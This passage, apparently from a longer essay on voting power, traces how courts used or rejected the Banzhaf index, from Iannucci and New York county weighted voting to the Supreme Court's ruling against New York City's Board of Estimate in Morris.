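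Chief Judge Fuld, citing Banzhaf's 1965 article, held that a legislator's mathematical chance of casting the decisive vote had to be roughly proportional to the population he represented. A plan that gave 60 percent of the votes to a representative of 60 percent of the people would be invalid, because he would have all the power under simple majority rule. Fuld did not object if some members had more influence through expertise, wealth or reputation. He also considered practical experience with a plan irrelevant, because the only criterion was each legislator's theoretical power.

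The court therefore required counties that wanted weighted voting to produce computer analyses showing that their plans were fair. Neither county had done so, and both had to submit new plans. Fuld acknowledged the danger of a "mathematical quagmire" that only experts with computers could understand. Judge Breitel dissented, arguing that challengers should have to prove a plan unfair and that counties needed room to experiment.

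*Iannucci* gave the Banzhaf value an official use. Walther reports that by 1976 at least 22 of the 57 New York counties outside New York City had adopted weighted voting. *League of Women Voters of Nassau County v. Nassau County Board* recounts that the Court of Appeals let Nassau County keep an illegal weighted system until after the 1970 census. A computer analyst then examined more than 2,000 combinations of votes, according to the appeal from Pittoni's ruling in *Franklin v. Krause*. The board chose a plan with a total of 130 votes.

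Fuld required legislators' power to be proportional to population. Under Banzhaf's own model, in which citizens vote by tossing coins, equal influence for citizens instead requires legislators' power to be proportional to the square root of population. Walther used this as the goal in designing weights. On the evidence of Gelman and colleagues, Fuld's simpler standard comes closer to giving citizens equal influence.

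The federal courts were less receptive. In *Whitcomb v. Chavis* (1971), a case about multi-member districts in Indiana, the US Supreme Court declined to rely on Banzhaf's method because it ignored party, race and past voting. The Court rejected it again in *Board of Estimate of City of New York v. Morris* (1989), this time for a body with weighted votes. The mayor and two other officials elected by the whole city had two votes each, and the presidents of the five boroughs had one each, so the game was [6; 2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1]. Brooklyn had more than six times as many people as Staten Island but the same single vote.

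The city used the Banzhaf index to argue that this inequality was modest. Each borough president had 24 swings and each citywide member had 52. The Court's opinion gives 48 and 104 because it counts each swing twice. The city divided each member's share of the swings by the square root of the population the member represented, then added the results for the four members each resident helped elect. This gave a maximum deviation from equality of 30.8 percent. A count based on population gave 78 percent, or 132.9 percent without the citywide members.

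Justice White, writing for the Court, gave several reasons for preferring population. He argued that the right to vote has value in itself, so a citizen who elects one representative while an equally large district elects two has lost something, whatever his chance of deciding an election. White also found the Banzhaf index unrealistic, because it tended to leave out partisanship, race and voting habits and did not reflect how the board worked in practice. He conceded that counting population might be imperfect too, but said it at least ensured that representatives had constituencies of similar size. The Court accepted the figure of 78 percent and held the board unconstitutional. Justice Blackmun, concurring, wrote that even 30.8 percent would have been too much.

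White's first reason does not depend on any model of voting, so no evidence about elections could answer it. His complaint that the method is unrealistic is empirical, and later work by Gelman and colleagues supports it where the city's calculation was weakest. By the square-root method, a Staten Island resident had about 1.3 times the voting power of a Brooklyn resident. Replacing the square root of population with its 0.9 power, while keeping the same swings on the board, raises the ratio to about 2.3. The count the Court accepted, which divides the six citywide votes among the boroughs by population, gave Staten Island 2.8 times as many votes per resident as Brooklyn.
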